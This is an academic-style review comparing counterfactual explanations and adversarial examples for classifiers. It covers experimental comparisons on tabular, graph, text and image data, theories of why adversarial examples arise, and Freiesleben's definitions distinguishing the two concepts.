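The correlations for logistic regression are lower than they should be. On a linear model, all three direct methods change a person's features along the weight vector w, so their changes should have the same ranking for any λ and c. On synthetic data with two features, Wachter's counterfactuals and DeepFool's adversarial examples were identical. On the real datasets, the correlations with Wachter's method were between 0.88 and 0.95. In five of the six comparisons, they were lower than on the network, where the theorems guarantee less.

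Pawelczyk and colleagues don't explain this gap. One possible cause is that they used the Adam optimiser for Wachter's method. Adam rescales each feature's step by the recent size of that feature's gradient. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), plain gradient descent moves straight towards δ = (0.36, 0.48). When λ is close to zero, Adam changes both features by equal amounts and meets the boundary at about (0.43, 0.43), which is the L∞ solution. The distance term then pulls the solution along the boundary towards (0.36, 0.48), but only weakly because λ is small. A search that stops as soon as the decision changes doesn't reach that point. The Carlini-Wagner attack's limits on each feature's range could also change the ranking. The gap probably comes from how the methods were implemented, since their objectives agree on these models.

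### How much of the agreement was built in

The near-perfect agreement between the two latent-space methods is weak evidence, because Pawelczyk and colleagues gave the natural attack the same autoencoder as C-CHVAE.

A correlation of 1.00 is still surprising for two random searches. Reconstruction error may explain it. The COMPAS autoencoder compressed each person to five numbers, and a decoder can't recover every detail from so short a code. Suppose a person's features are (0.9, 0.1) and the autoencoder returns (0.6, 0.3) from the unchanged code. Both methods then start with a perturbation of (−0.3, 0.2) before searching. If this shared error is large compared with the changes from the search, the rankings will agree wherever the searches end. A test with separately trained generative models, as in the original methods, would show how much agreement remains.

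The set-up also brought Wachter's method closer to the attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues say that counterfactual methods generally restrict changes to attributes such as race, age and gender, but the team lifted these restrictions to make the comparison fair. They also replaced Wachter's weighted L1 norm with plain L2, which spreads the change over more features, as attacks on tabular data do. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) tested five attacks, including DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and found that on two of its datasets they tended to alter almost every feature. Advice to change almost everything would be of little use to a loan applicant, so the version of Wachter's method that agreed with the attacks was not the one best suited to giving advice.

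How similar the results are also depends on which methods are compared. Pawelczyk and colleagues surveyed both literatures and picked pairs of methods with similar objectives. Their survey also lists a counterfactual method that respects causal relations between features and another that uses integer programming to find changes a person could make. They tested neither, though one would expect these methods to differ most from an attack.

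Finally, nobody checked whether the models misclassified the altered records. Freiesleben treats the relation to the true label as one of two formal differences between counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but in these experiments an "adversarial example" is whatever an attack algorithm returned. The German Credit models were wrong about more than a quarter of applications, so some of the applicants they rejected presumably deserved credit. An attack that gets such a person approved corrects a mistake. Nobody showed the altered records to a loan officer, either, to see whether they would deceive a person. The experiments show that the algorithms often return similar points, but not which of these points are adversarial in the stricter sense.

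### Deleting edges from graphs

Some data come as graphs, which are nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network classifies a node, or a whole graph, partly from the edges. A counterfactual explanation for such a model is usually a small set of edges whose deletion would change the output.

Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence*, tried to reproduce five counterfactual methods for graphs and compared two of them directly with attacks. They mostly reproduced the published results, though missing data and memory limits prevented some runs. They say the literature contains no empirical comparisons of counterfactuals and adversarial examples, which overlooks the work on tabular data but may be true for graphs.

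The node classification experiment compared CF², a counterfactual method, with Nettack, a 2018 attack that targets individual nodes. It used BA-Shapes, a synthetic graph of 700 nodes that contains small house-shaped patterns. The main measure was necessity, the share of cases where deleting the chosen edges changes the model's output. Nettack changed the output more often than CF² when only a few deletions were allowed.

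For whole graphs, Mohammadi and colleagues used Mutagenicity, a set of 4,337 molecules that the model classifies as mutagenic or not. GCFExplainer, a counterfactual method, had higher coverage and lower cost than an attack called Meta Attack. Coverage is the share of input graphs that have a nearby counterfactual in a small common set, and cost is the distance from the inputs to those counterfactuals. They plotted the results without printing the values, so the size of each advantage is hard to judge.

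The result for Nettack depends on how it was adapted for the comparison. Nettack normally adds edges as well as deleting them, but here it could only delete edges within three steps of the node, to match CF². *ATEX-CF* (2026) notes that attacks on graphs often work by adding edges, while counterfactual methods have historically focused on deleting them. The restricted Nettack was solving the counterfactual problem with an attacker's optimiser. Its success shows that the optimiser is good at solving that problem, but is little evidence of whether an unrestricted attack would resemble an explanation.

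The necessity score is also unstable. When Mohammadi and colleagues reproduced CF², it ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 depending on the classifier and preprocessing, so a small lead for Nettack could easily disappear with a different classifier. On BA-Shapes, CF² scored 0.73 and deleted 5.7 edges on average, while CF-GNNExplainer, another counterfactual method, scored 0.61 and deleted 2.39.

Meta Attack's worse result is even harder to interpret. Meta Attack is designed to degrade a model's overall performance, whereas GCFExplainer looks for a small set of counterfactuals that represents many inputs, which is what coverage measures.

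Neither comparison measured whether the attack and the counterfactual method chose the same edges. The two methods could have identical necessity scores and delete different parts of the graph. With BA-Shapes, it would also be possible to check whether the deleted edges belong to one of the planted houses, the pattern that defines the class. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a thesis with a chapter on CF-GNNExplainer, uses the method's accuracy to argue that its counterfactuals are informative and not adversarial. Mohammadi and colleagues report no such test for Nettack.

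### Text and images

Comparisons on text suggest that attacks and counterfactual methods can change a model's output about equally often but produce very different sentences. *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (2021) compared a counterfactual method called CLOSS with a version of HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which words to replace. CLOSS failed to change the output slightly more often than HotFlip on a question-answering dataset and slightly less often on film reviews. Unlike HotFlip, CLOSS uses a language model to propose plausible replacements. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) treats attacks as one way of generating counterfactuals and reports that the text they produce tends to score poorly on plausibility.

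For images, *Looking in the mirror* (2025) used the same tests on several counterfactual methods and an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the score of the target class, while keeping it within a set distance of the original. One test was meant to expose adversarial outputs. It blurred each altered image slightly, which should remove imperceptible changes, and checked whether the model still assigned the new class.

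| Benchmark | PGD images given the new class | Still given it after blurring |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 74% |
| Second | 100% | 88% |
| Third | 99% | 99% |

Most of the attack's images passed, and on the third benchmark blurring made no difference. A counterfactual method could therefore pass this test and still be producing adversarial examples. *Looking in the mirror* similarly warns that an adversarial example can score well on the paper's measures of closeness and realism.

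*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make counterfactuals for several classifiers, then checked the class of the altered images with an independent judge, or oracle. The classifiers changed their outputs as intended, but for all except one, the altered images did not really belong to the new class, and the paper calls them adversarial examples. The exception was the only robust model in the set, meaning that small perturbations do not easily change its output. For that model, the oracle agreed with the new class about 70% of the time.

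## Why does the same search explain a loan decision but produce noise in an image?

The search for the nearest input with a different output can return a plain statement about income when the input is a loan application. When the input is a photograph, the search tends to return an image that looks the same, and the perturbation looks like static when magnified. Browne and Swift call this "the explanatory divide" and ask how the same computation can explain the loan decision but make the image decision look more baffling.

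Their standard for an explanation comes from Tim Miller, who reviewed research on how people explain things to each other. He concluded that explanations contrast what happened with something that didn't, pick out a few causes from many, and suit what the listener already knows. He also found that statistics rarely satisfy people unless they are given a cause too. The statement about income meets this standard well. The altered photograph offers a contrast, but it doesn't pick out a few causes and isn't in terms a viewer knows.

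### Is the distance to blame?

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why attacks on images don't yield explanations. One was that most attacks measure distance in ways that favour small changes to many variables. If this were the only reason, an attack that changed very few pixels should read like an explanation.

Browne and Swift reply with the sparsest attack possible. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel by any amount. Their search uses only the network's class probabilities. It starts with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, and combines them to make 400 new ones. Each new candidate replaces its parent if it works better, and the process repeats up to 100 times.

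| Images | Networks attacked | Images that one pixel could push into another class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | three | 64–73% |
| CIFAR-10, original test set | three | 23–35% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 16% |

CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. The Kaggle version includes rotated, blurred and otherwise degraded copies. On that version, Su and colleagues also counted images that the networks had misclassified from the start. One pixel is enough in the majority of cases only on the Kaggle version, though Browne and Swift make the claim without that restriction.

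Their argument still holds with the lower figures, because it requires only that some sparse changes explain nothing. Su and colleagues could move one picture of a dog into any of the other nine classes by changing one pixel. This produces statements like "The network would have classified the picture as a ship if this pixel had been yellow." Such a statement may be true, and it is short, but it does not help anyone understand why the network classified the picture as a dog.

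The L1 norm that Wachter and colleagues prefer would not help either. On ImageNet, the successful one-pixel changes averaged 158 of 255 levels in each of the three colour channels, which gives an L1 size of 474. Faint static that changes all 154,587 values in the image by just one level has an L1 size more than 300 times as large. Minimising L1 would therefore favour the single pixel over the static, but the single pixel is no better as an explanation.

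*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) reports that a network vulnerable to spread-out perturbations may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. The two may therefore be separate weaknesses. Browne and Swift accept that sparse counterfactuals are preferable to dense ones, and the one-pixel attack shows only that sparsity isn't enough to make a counterfactual explanatory.

### Is a perturbed image a possible world?

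Wachter and colleagues' other reason was that perturbed images seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", and so don't come from a possible world. They thought this mattered at least as much as closeness. They also said that counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them, so they did not claim that their method would work on photographs.

Browne and Swift object that people already live among manipulated images, and that adversarial images can exist as physical objects. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to an ImageNet classifier. They used 102 images for each setting.

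The table shows two of their attacks. The fast attack takes one step, changing every value by the full permitted amount in whichever direction raises the network's error. The least-likely-class attack takes many small steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The percentages are the network's classification accuracy.

| Attack and largest change per value | Adversarial files | Photos of adversarial prints | Photos of unaltered prints |
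|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 levels | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Fast, 4 levels | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% |
| Least-likely class, 16 levels | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Least-likely class, 4 levels | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

The cruder attack survived printing much better. At 16 levels, it fooled the network about as often on paper as in the original file. The least-likely-class attack was far more effective on files, but at 4 levels the camera removed almost all of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that such subtle perturbations depend on a delicate match between pixel values. A search for the smallest possible change would presumably produce similarly fragile perturbations.

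All the photographs were taken roughly straight on, in normal indoor light. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) concludes that the printed examples seem to work only in such limited settings.

The prints show that adversarial images are literally possible. But "possible world" can also mean the kind of scene that a camera ordinarily records. In that sense, Browne and Swift partly agree with Wachter and colleagues, because they concede that noise with such specific properties seems unlikely to occur by chance. This weaker claim matters because a classifier learns from ordinary photographs.

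### "No explanation without semantics"

Browne and Swift answer that "there can be no explanation without semantics", where semantics is the relation between a sign and what it stands for. Income, grade-point average and body-mass index stand for things that people know about. If the counterfactual for a hiring decision changes the applicant's gender, it explains the decision, even though it is also a good reason to overturn it.

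The redness of a single pixel means almost nothing on its own. The features a person would cite to explain why a picture shows a building are spread over many pixels, in patterns that vary from picture to picture. A list of pixel values and a list of facts about a loan applicant are mathematically the same sort of object, so no improvement to the search algorithm can give individual pixels the meaning they lack.

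As a remedy, Browne and Swift propose looking for meaning inside the network. A neural network has hidden layers of neurons between its input and its output, and each neuron produces a number called its activation. If researchers knew what the neurons stood for, a counterfactual could change activations instead of pixels. In their invented example, a network labels an image "building" because neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, has an activation of 0.32. With an activation of 0.87, the label would have been "car".

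They admit that this is some way off. Researchers had found a neuron that responded to golf balls, tennis balls and footballs, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no discernible meaning. Combinations of neurons seem to be just as meaningful as single ones, so the number of candidates is essentially infinite. Browne and Swift conclude that either these meanings don't exist or nobody has yet developed the tools to find them.

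Even a perfect dictionary of neurons would leave a problem they don't discuss. All the activations in a layer come from the same pixels, so there may be no image in which the hubcap neuron rises to 0.87 and every other neuron stays the same. A search over activations could return a combination that no photograph produces and so, like a search over pixels, fail to describe a possible world.

There is also evidence that the difference doesn't depend entirely on what the inputs mean. Freiesleben cites Ballet and colleagues, who attacked loan models whose inputs are all meaningful. He also cites image counterfactuals that people can read, even though the individual pixels mean no more than they do in other images. Van Looveren and Klaise guided their search with prototypes, or typical examples, and Goyal and colleagues used differently classified images to find the regions that shift a classification.

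Browne and Swift could reply that the readable counterfactuals change patterns, such as pen strokes, and that patterns do have meaning. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why an unguided search so rarely finds a pen stroke. The answer depends on the number of inputs and on where the model's decision boundary lies.

### How a small change hides among many inputs

Take a linear model with n inputs and weights of equal size, scaled so that ‖w‖₂ = 1. Each weight is then 1/√n in size. Suppose an input falls 3 points short of the boundary. If every value moves by ε in the direction that helps, the score rises by

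n × ε × 1/√n = ε√n

so closing the gap takes ε = 3/√n.

| Input | n | Change needed in each value |
|---|---|---|
| Form with 10 features | 10 | 0.95 |
| Digit, 28 × 28 pixels | 784 | 0.107 (27 grey levels of 255) |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.008 (2 grey levels of 255) |

The perturbation has an L2 length of 3 in every row. If the features on the form run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.95 moves each one across nearly its whole range, and any applicant would notice it. But a change of two grey levels in a photograph is invisible.

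Random noise moves the score much less than an adversarial change of the same size, because its effects mostly cancel out. With ‖w‖₂ = 1, independent noise with standard deviation σ in every value shifts the score by about σ, however many values there are. To move the score by 3, the noise in the colour image would have to be almost 400 times as strong as the adversarial change. This is why a network could recognise Szegedy and colleagues' digits under heavy noise but misclassify them after a faint adversarial change.

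*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* makes this argument in general form. An ordinary digital image doesn't record differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should ignore a change that small in every pixel. But a linear model adds up all the changes, and in a large image the total can change the predicted class.

The table assumes that the gap stays at 3 as the number of inputs grows. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the images' scores grow too. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the widest margin between two classes, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They then trained another on the same digits enlarged from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200.

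Making the SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the enlarged ones. Both come to about 0.16 per pixel. The enlarged images had more than 50 times as many pixels, but the perturbation was no harder to see. So a large number of inputs makes a short perturbation invisible, but it doesn't explain why a short perturbation is enough to reach the boundary.

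### Where the data leave the boundary free

A small loan model shows how the boundary can come to lie so close. Suppose a form asks for annual salary and monthly pay, and the software multiplies the monthly figure by 12. Call the results s and t, both in thousands of euros. For real applicants s and t are equal, so these two models treat all of them identically:

Model A: f = (s + t)/2 − 30

Model B: f = (s + t)/2 + 10(s − t) − 30

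An applicant with s = t = 29 scores −1 under both models. For model A, the nearest approved point raises both figures by 1, so the advice is to earn €1,000 more a year. For model B, the nearest approved point is 20 times closer, but it raises the annual salary by €52 while lowering the monthly pay by about €4, and no employer could do both.

Wachter and colleagues' distance makes this worse. The two columns vary equally across applicants, so dividing by their variability changes nothing, and minimising the L1 norm changes only the annual salary. The applicant learns that she would have got the loan with €95 more a year. If she gets that raise, her monthly pay also goes up, her score rises by less than a tenth of a point, and the bank rejects her again. The explanation looks ordinary, and the clear meaning of both inputs helps only if someone thinks to compare them.

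Photographs contain many such near-duplicates. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the differences between them vary much less than overall brightness does. A model can give these differences large weights with little effect on how it classifies ordinary photographs. The smallest change that reaches the boundary then pushes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which looks like static. The changed image also lies where the model had few or no training examples, because ordinary photographs don't vary in that way.

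Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. The boundary separates the classes correctly where there are data, but it is tilted so far that it lies close to them. Tilting reduces accuracy very little. In one of their calculations, the variance of the data is a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of points.

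They also built an image problem where the plain search produces an excellent counterfactual. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the pixels in the right half about equally. Starting from a black-sided image, the nearest point on the boundary has a grey right half, and moving the same distance further turns it white. The search does this by changing individual pixels, without any information about what they represent.

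Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. An SVM with some regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting every training example exactly, still gave readable perturbations. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted even the noise images. Its weights turned about 87° away from the direction between the average images of the two classes, and its perturbations became faint, meaningless static. The two SVMs differed only in how they fitted the training data, so the meaning of the inputs can't explain why their perturbations differed.

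With handwritten 3s and 7s, the angle went from about 4° under the strongest regularisation to 83° under weak regularisation, and the lowest test error was somewhere in between. Tanay and Griffin suggest that adversarial examples for deep networks may also come from overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training data. But one of their results complicates this, because it shows that a strongly tilted model can be more accurate. When they rescaled each pixel by how much it varied, test error fell slightly, to 1.2%, even though the angle was about 86° and changes to pixels away from the digit could switch the predicted class.

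### Linearity against tilting

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial examples to linearity instead. Engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. As a result, small changes to the input add up as they do in a linear model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived the fast attack from this idea. With changes of 0.25 per pixel, the attack caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits.

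Moving a digit steadily along the attack's direction changed the class scores in nearly straight segments, and the network kept predicting wrong classes over long stretches. This counted against an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets, scattered among correctly classified images like rational numbers among the reals. The network was right only in a thin region around the data. It also assigned a digit class with more than 50% probability to 98% of images made of random noise. Both accounts therefore describe classifiers as unreliable away from their training data, but they give different causes.

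*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) draws two predictions from the linear account, that all linear classifiers should have adversarial examples and that the problem should get worse as the number of inputs grows. Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images are a convincing counterexample to the first prediction, although the classification task is very artificial. Their enlarged digits are a weaker counterexample to the second, because enlarging a digit by interpolation adds pixels but hardly any new detail, whereas taking a photograph at higher resolution adds both.

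The two sides even disagree about what a perturbation looks like. The 2014 paper shows the weights of a linear model trained on 3s and 7s and says that people would not readily connect them with the difference between the two digits. Tanay and Griffin see the weights as roughly the average 3 minus the average 7.

The linear account better explains why one adversarial example often fools several models. If each model had overfitted in its own way, there would be little reason for their mistakes to agree. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found that a deep network and a simple, nearly linear classifier chose the same wrong class for 84.6% of the adversarial digits that both misclassified.

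Later tests have been less favorable to this explanation. Su and colleagues argue that small changes adding up over many pixels may not be necessary to explain the vulnerability, since changing one pixel can be enough. But their attack changes that pixel by a large amount, so it provides little evidence about attacks that spread a faint change over the whole image.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear account more directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and the paper shows that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces. The path between them also crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption, since the account was taken to imply that both images lie on the same piece. The result does refute that strict version, but class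 scores can still change almost linearly along a path that crosses many pieces if the slope changes little at each join. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy saw class scores change in long, nearly straight segments along the attack's direction, so a looser version could still be true.

### Where the explanation stands in 2026

Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Some have argued that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, no matter how the model is trained. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) traces this line of work to Gilmer and colleagues, who showed that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier when the data lie on concentric high-dimensional spheres.

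On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point is close to any region that isn't extremely small. Suppose a classifier is right on 99.9% of a sphere of radius 1. In 10 dimensions, its errors can be grouped so that half of all points are at least 0.9 away from them. In 150,528 dimensions, at least half of all points lie within about 0.008 of an error, however the errors are arranged.

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the sphere results as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice by itself. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* also reports a contrasting theorem that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class occupies a sufficiently concentrated part of the input space. It is an open question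 which assumption better describes natural images.

Tilting is still a possible explanation. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why perturbations of adversarially trained models stay closer to realistic images. Ilyas and colleagues instead argue that models learn real but fragile patterns in the data that people don't use.

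*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes that the set of images a network assigns to a class has far too many dimensions, and that adversarial examples will persist until that number falls. It also cites 2019 work that found adversarial examples on the data manifold, so a lack of nearby training data can't fully explain them. Restricting a counterfactual search to realistic images therefore won't remove every adversarial result.

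Most of this research concerns untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network assigns any wrong class. But a person who asks why a network didn't label a picture "car" needs the nearest image that it would label "car", which may be much further away than the nearest misclassified image. A theorem about the nearest misclassified image therefore doesn't show whether the nearest image labeled "car" will look like a car or like static.

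## Is the difference one of purpose, or of whether the model is wrong?

The position of the decision boundary explains why the same search can end in a readable digit or in static, but it doesn't settle which results to call counterfactual explanations and which to call adversarial examples. Many researchers call an altered input adversarial if someone means it to deceive. Freiesleben calls it adversarial only if the model gets it wrong.

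### Explaining and deceiving

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers on counterfactual methods and concluded that "counterfactual explanation" and "adversarial example" are not interchangeable terms. They accept that the optimisation problems are similar but think the requirements differ. In their example, a bank refuses Alice a mortgage based on her income, credit score, education and age. She wants advice she can act on, with small changes to only a few things, that would leave her similar to people in the bank's data. The advice should also account for cause and effect, since she can't earn another degree without getting older.

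Several of these requirements can enter the search as extra terms. Verma and colleagues build up to

minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) + g(x′ − x) + l(x′; X)

where x′ ranges over inputs that Alice could bring about and y′ is the decision she wants. The term g penalises changes to many features, and l penalises distance from the training data X. An attacker mainly wants a change that nobody notices. So the two fields share an objective only as long as nobody adds their own requirements to it.

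Others define adversarial examples by their purpose. Freiesleben reports that Dandl and colleagues, and also Molnar, describe them as counterfactuals that aim to deceive. Grath and colleagues distinguish explaining a decision from merely flipping it, since an explanation points out the change and an attack hides it. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* defines an adversarial example as a counterfactual with an incorrect prediction, but also names intent as the main difference.

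Freiesleben objects that counterfactuals and adversarial examples don't each have a purpose of their own. Someone may ask for a counterfactual to learn how to cheat, and an attacker may want realistic inputs because they are harder to detect. When the person seeking a counterfactual and the attacker want the same things, their searches may return the same point. He thinks a proper distinction should be "universal, objective, and independent of the agent's intentions", and he regards Grath's contrast as a difference in presentation.

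One point can serve several purposes. In *Counterfactual Explanations & Adversarial Examples* (2020), an earlier version of his paper, Freiesleben imagines a bank that collects its data from a dog club in Zurich and an animal protection club in Ukraine. Its model learns to lend to anyone with at least two dogs. An applicant with a low salary and one dog finds out that she would have got the loan with one more dog. This helps her understand the model and gives her grounds to complain about it. If she is desperate for money, she could also use it to deceive the bank.

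Deception is also a poor criterion because adversarial examples can be made without any intent to deceive. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to study how networks behave, and nobody doubts that the altered images are adversarial examples.

Still, a good definition can depend on people's intentions. Gardeners use the word "weed" without difficulty, although no botanical property separates weeds from other plants. "Explanation" may be a similar word. Freiesleben himself distinguishes the altered input, which is a list of numbers, from what people do with it. He defines a counterfactual explanation as a presentation of a counterfactual that a human can understand, so his definition already depends on the audience.

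Whether something counts as an explanation probably depends on purpose too. The loan form with two extra pets is useless as financial advice to the applicant, but it is an excellent explanation for the engineer who built the model, because it reveals that the model's decision depends on the number of pets. Who reads the form affects whether it explains what they want to know, but not whether it is the nearest approved form. Purpose can therefore help to define explanations even if it can't sort the points that a search returns.

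### Freiesleben's definitions

Freiesleben formally defines the points themselves, assuming a model f, an input x and a distance d that must be symmetric and zero only between identical inputs.

- An alternative to x is any input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An ε-alternative is an alternative with d(x′, x) < ε.
- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An adversarial is an ε-alternative that the model misclassifies, so f(x′) differs from the true label of x′.

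Some inputs have no true label, because experts disagree about them or because they are too unrealistic to have one. These inputs can't be adversarial, but they can be counterfactuals, as can inputs that the model classifies correctly or incorrectly.

The pet-and-salary model shows how the definitions work. It approves anyone for whom s + 0.5p is at least 29.5, where s is salary in thousands of euros and p is the number of pets. The applicant has €28,000 and one pet. Suppose, for now, that people repay if they earn at least €29,000 and default otherwise, however many pets they have. The table uses the L1 norm on s and p, and sets ε at 2.5.

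| Altered form | Distance | Model's output | What would happen | Counterfactual? | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €29,000, 1 pet | 1 | approved | repays | yes | no |
| €28,000, 3 pets | 2 | approved | defaults | no | yes |
| €29,000, 3 pets | 3 | approved | repays | no | no |
| €28,000, 2 pets | 1 | rejected | defaults | no | no |

The raise is a counterfactual but not adversarial, and the extra pets are the reverse, so neither class contains the other. The form with both changes is only an alternative.

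If the bank records salaries in plain euros, adding the extra pets becomes a smaller change than the raise. The form with three pets is then both the counterfactual and an adversarial example, and the raise is neither, even though the model, the applicant and the facts about repayment are unchanged. The definitions are precise, but they depend on every arbitrary choice made in defining the distance.

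They also make the distinction depend on intentions again. Freiesleben says that whether an input counts as adversarial depends on how close to the original the attacker requires it to be, so the attacker's aims determine the maximum distance, ε. In the table, an attacker who sets ε at 1.5 finds no adversarial example. If ε is large enough, a 7 that the network misclassifies as a 5 is an adversarial example for every picture of a 0.

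A smaller problem is that Freiesleben says a counterfactual exists whenever an alternative does, which isn't always true if salaries can take any value. The rejected applicant has a counterfactual, because the boundary itself counts as approved and she can land exactly on it. But an approved applicant who asks what would have got her rejected has no nearest answer, because for every rejected form there is another slightly closer to the boundary. This does little harm in practice, since computers store numbers with limited precision.

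In the 2020 version, Freiesleben counted any alternative within ε as an "ε counterfactual" and defined an adversarial example as a counterfactual with the wrong output. Every adversarial example was therefore a counterfactual, as long as both used the same ε. An appendix presents this as a theorem, but it follows directly from the definitions. By 2022 he had reserved "counterfactual" for the nearest alternative, so an adversarial example that is further away no longer qualifies.

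The earlier definition of a nearest counterfactual also contains a mistake. It requires the point to lie strictly closer than ε and no alternative to lie within any smaller radius, but no point can meet both conditions. For example, if the point lies at distance 1 and ε is 1.2, a radius of 1.1 already contains it. Two of the theorem's four parts therefore compare empty sets. Allowing the distance to equal ε fixes the definition, and the later version avoids the problem by using the smallest distance directly.

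### The perfect classifier

Freiesleben's main argument against treating counterfactuals and adversarial examples as the same thing uses an imaginary image classifier that correctly labels every input that has a true label. If someone gives it a handwritten 3 and searches for the nearest image with a different output, the search might return a 9 that looks similar to the 3. This image is a counterfactual, but it isn't an adversarial example, because it does show a 9. No other image can fool the model either, so the model has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, and the two can't be the same.

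The example is oversimplified, because some scrawls between a legible 3 and a legible 9 are neither digit. They have no true label, so a perfect classifier may give them any output, and the nearest image with a new output will probably be a scrawl. The conclusion still holds, since an input without a true label can't be adversarial, but even a perfect classifier can have counterfactuals that nobody can read.

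If an adversarial example has to be an error, the argument shows that the two concepts differ. It doesn't affect the objective their methods share, because DeepFool and Wachter's method could both still search a perfect classifier for the smallest change that alters its output. The argument also doesn't show how often counterfactuals and adversarial examples coincide on real models, all of which make mistakes. When Pawelczyk and colleagues call the two equivalent under certain conditions, they are comparing methods that never use the true label.

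Someone who defines both terms by the objective, as Browne and Swift do in their formal comparison, can accept this account of the perfect classifier and add only that it has adversarial examples that happen to be classified correctly. Freiesleben thinks nobody would call these adversarial examples, because a correctly classified input is no use for an attack. He is right about what attackers want, but researchers do use the term more loosely, as DeepFool's definition and the experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues showed.

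Freiesleben compares counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples to the peaks and valleys of a curve, which are different even though the slope is zero at both. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a shared equation proves identity. But the comparison has a limit. One can tell a peak from a valley by looking at the curve nearby, whereas examining f can't reveal whether f(x′) is wrong, because the true label isn't part of the model. An algorithm with access only to the model therefore can't search specifically for misclassified inputs. Freiesleben acknowledges this when he says that attacks on images achieve misclassification more or less by accident.

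*Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) similarly argues that, in both literatures, the goals and methods of existing algorithms often don't match the requirement of misclassification. In its experiments on common datasets, the choice of model and distance often affected whether a result was adversarial more than the choice between a recourse algorithm and an attack did. Results were less adversarial when the model was robust and accurate, and a perfect classifier is the extreme case. Misclassification can therefore separate adversarial results from non-adversarial ones, but it doesn't reliably show which kind of algorithm produced them.

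### Which label is the true one?

Error can distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations only if there is a fact for the model to be wrong about. Freiesleben concedes that true labels are often expensive to obtain or unknown, and suggests that knowledge of what causes an outcome might one day replace them. A deeper problem is that it is often unclear what would make a label true.

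Even for photographs, someone has to decide whose judgement determines the true label. Freiesleben cites 2018 work by Elsayed and colleagues on adversarial examples that fool both computer vision models and people with limited time to look. If the true label is what people see at a glance, a perturbation that fools them changes the true label, and a network that agrees with them is correct. If an expert sets the true label after a long look, both the network and the people are wrong. Freiesleben's definition mentions expert evaluation, which favours the second standard.

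One could instead decide the correct label by where the image came from. A photograph taken of a cat would then count as a cat, whatever people see in it. This rule gives a clear answer for small perturbations but an absurd one for large perturbations, because the image would still count as a cat after someone had repainted it into a perfect picture of a dog.

Loans raise a different problem because there are only two classes. Lying about pets doesn't affect whether an applicant will repay, so if the lie reverses the bank's decision, it either makes a correct decision wrong or corrects a mistake. An applicant who would default and lies her way to approval has made an adversarial example. If someone who would repay tells the same lie, the bank makes the correct decision because of it. A definition by purpose would treat the two applicants alike because both deceived the bank, but a definition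 by error separates them because the model is wrong only about the one who would default.

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily have more adversarial examples, even though more of its original decisions are right. It would if crossing the decision boundary never changed the true label. But if the boundary lies where applicants' real prospects change, an applicant who crosses it by getting a raise has usually become a better risk. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee such a boundary, as Tanay and Griffin's tilted classifiers showed. This may be why *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* recommends a model that is robust as well as accurate.

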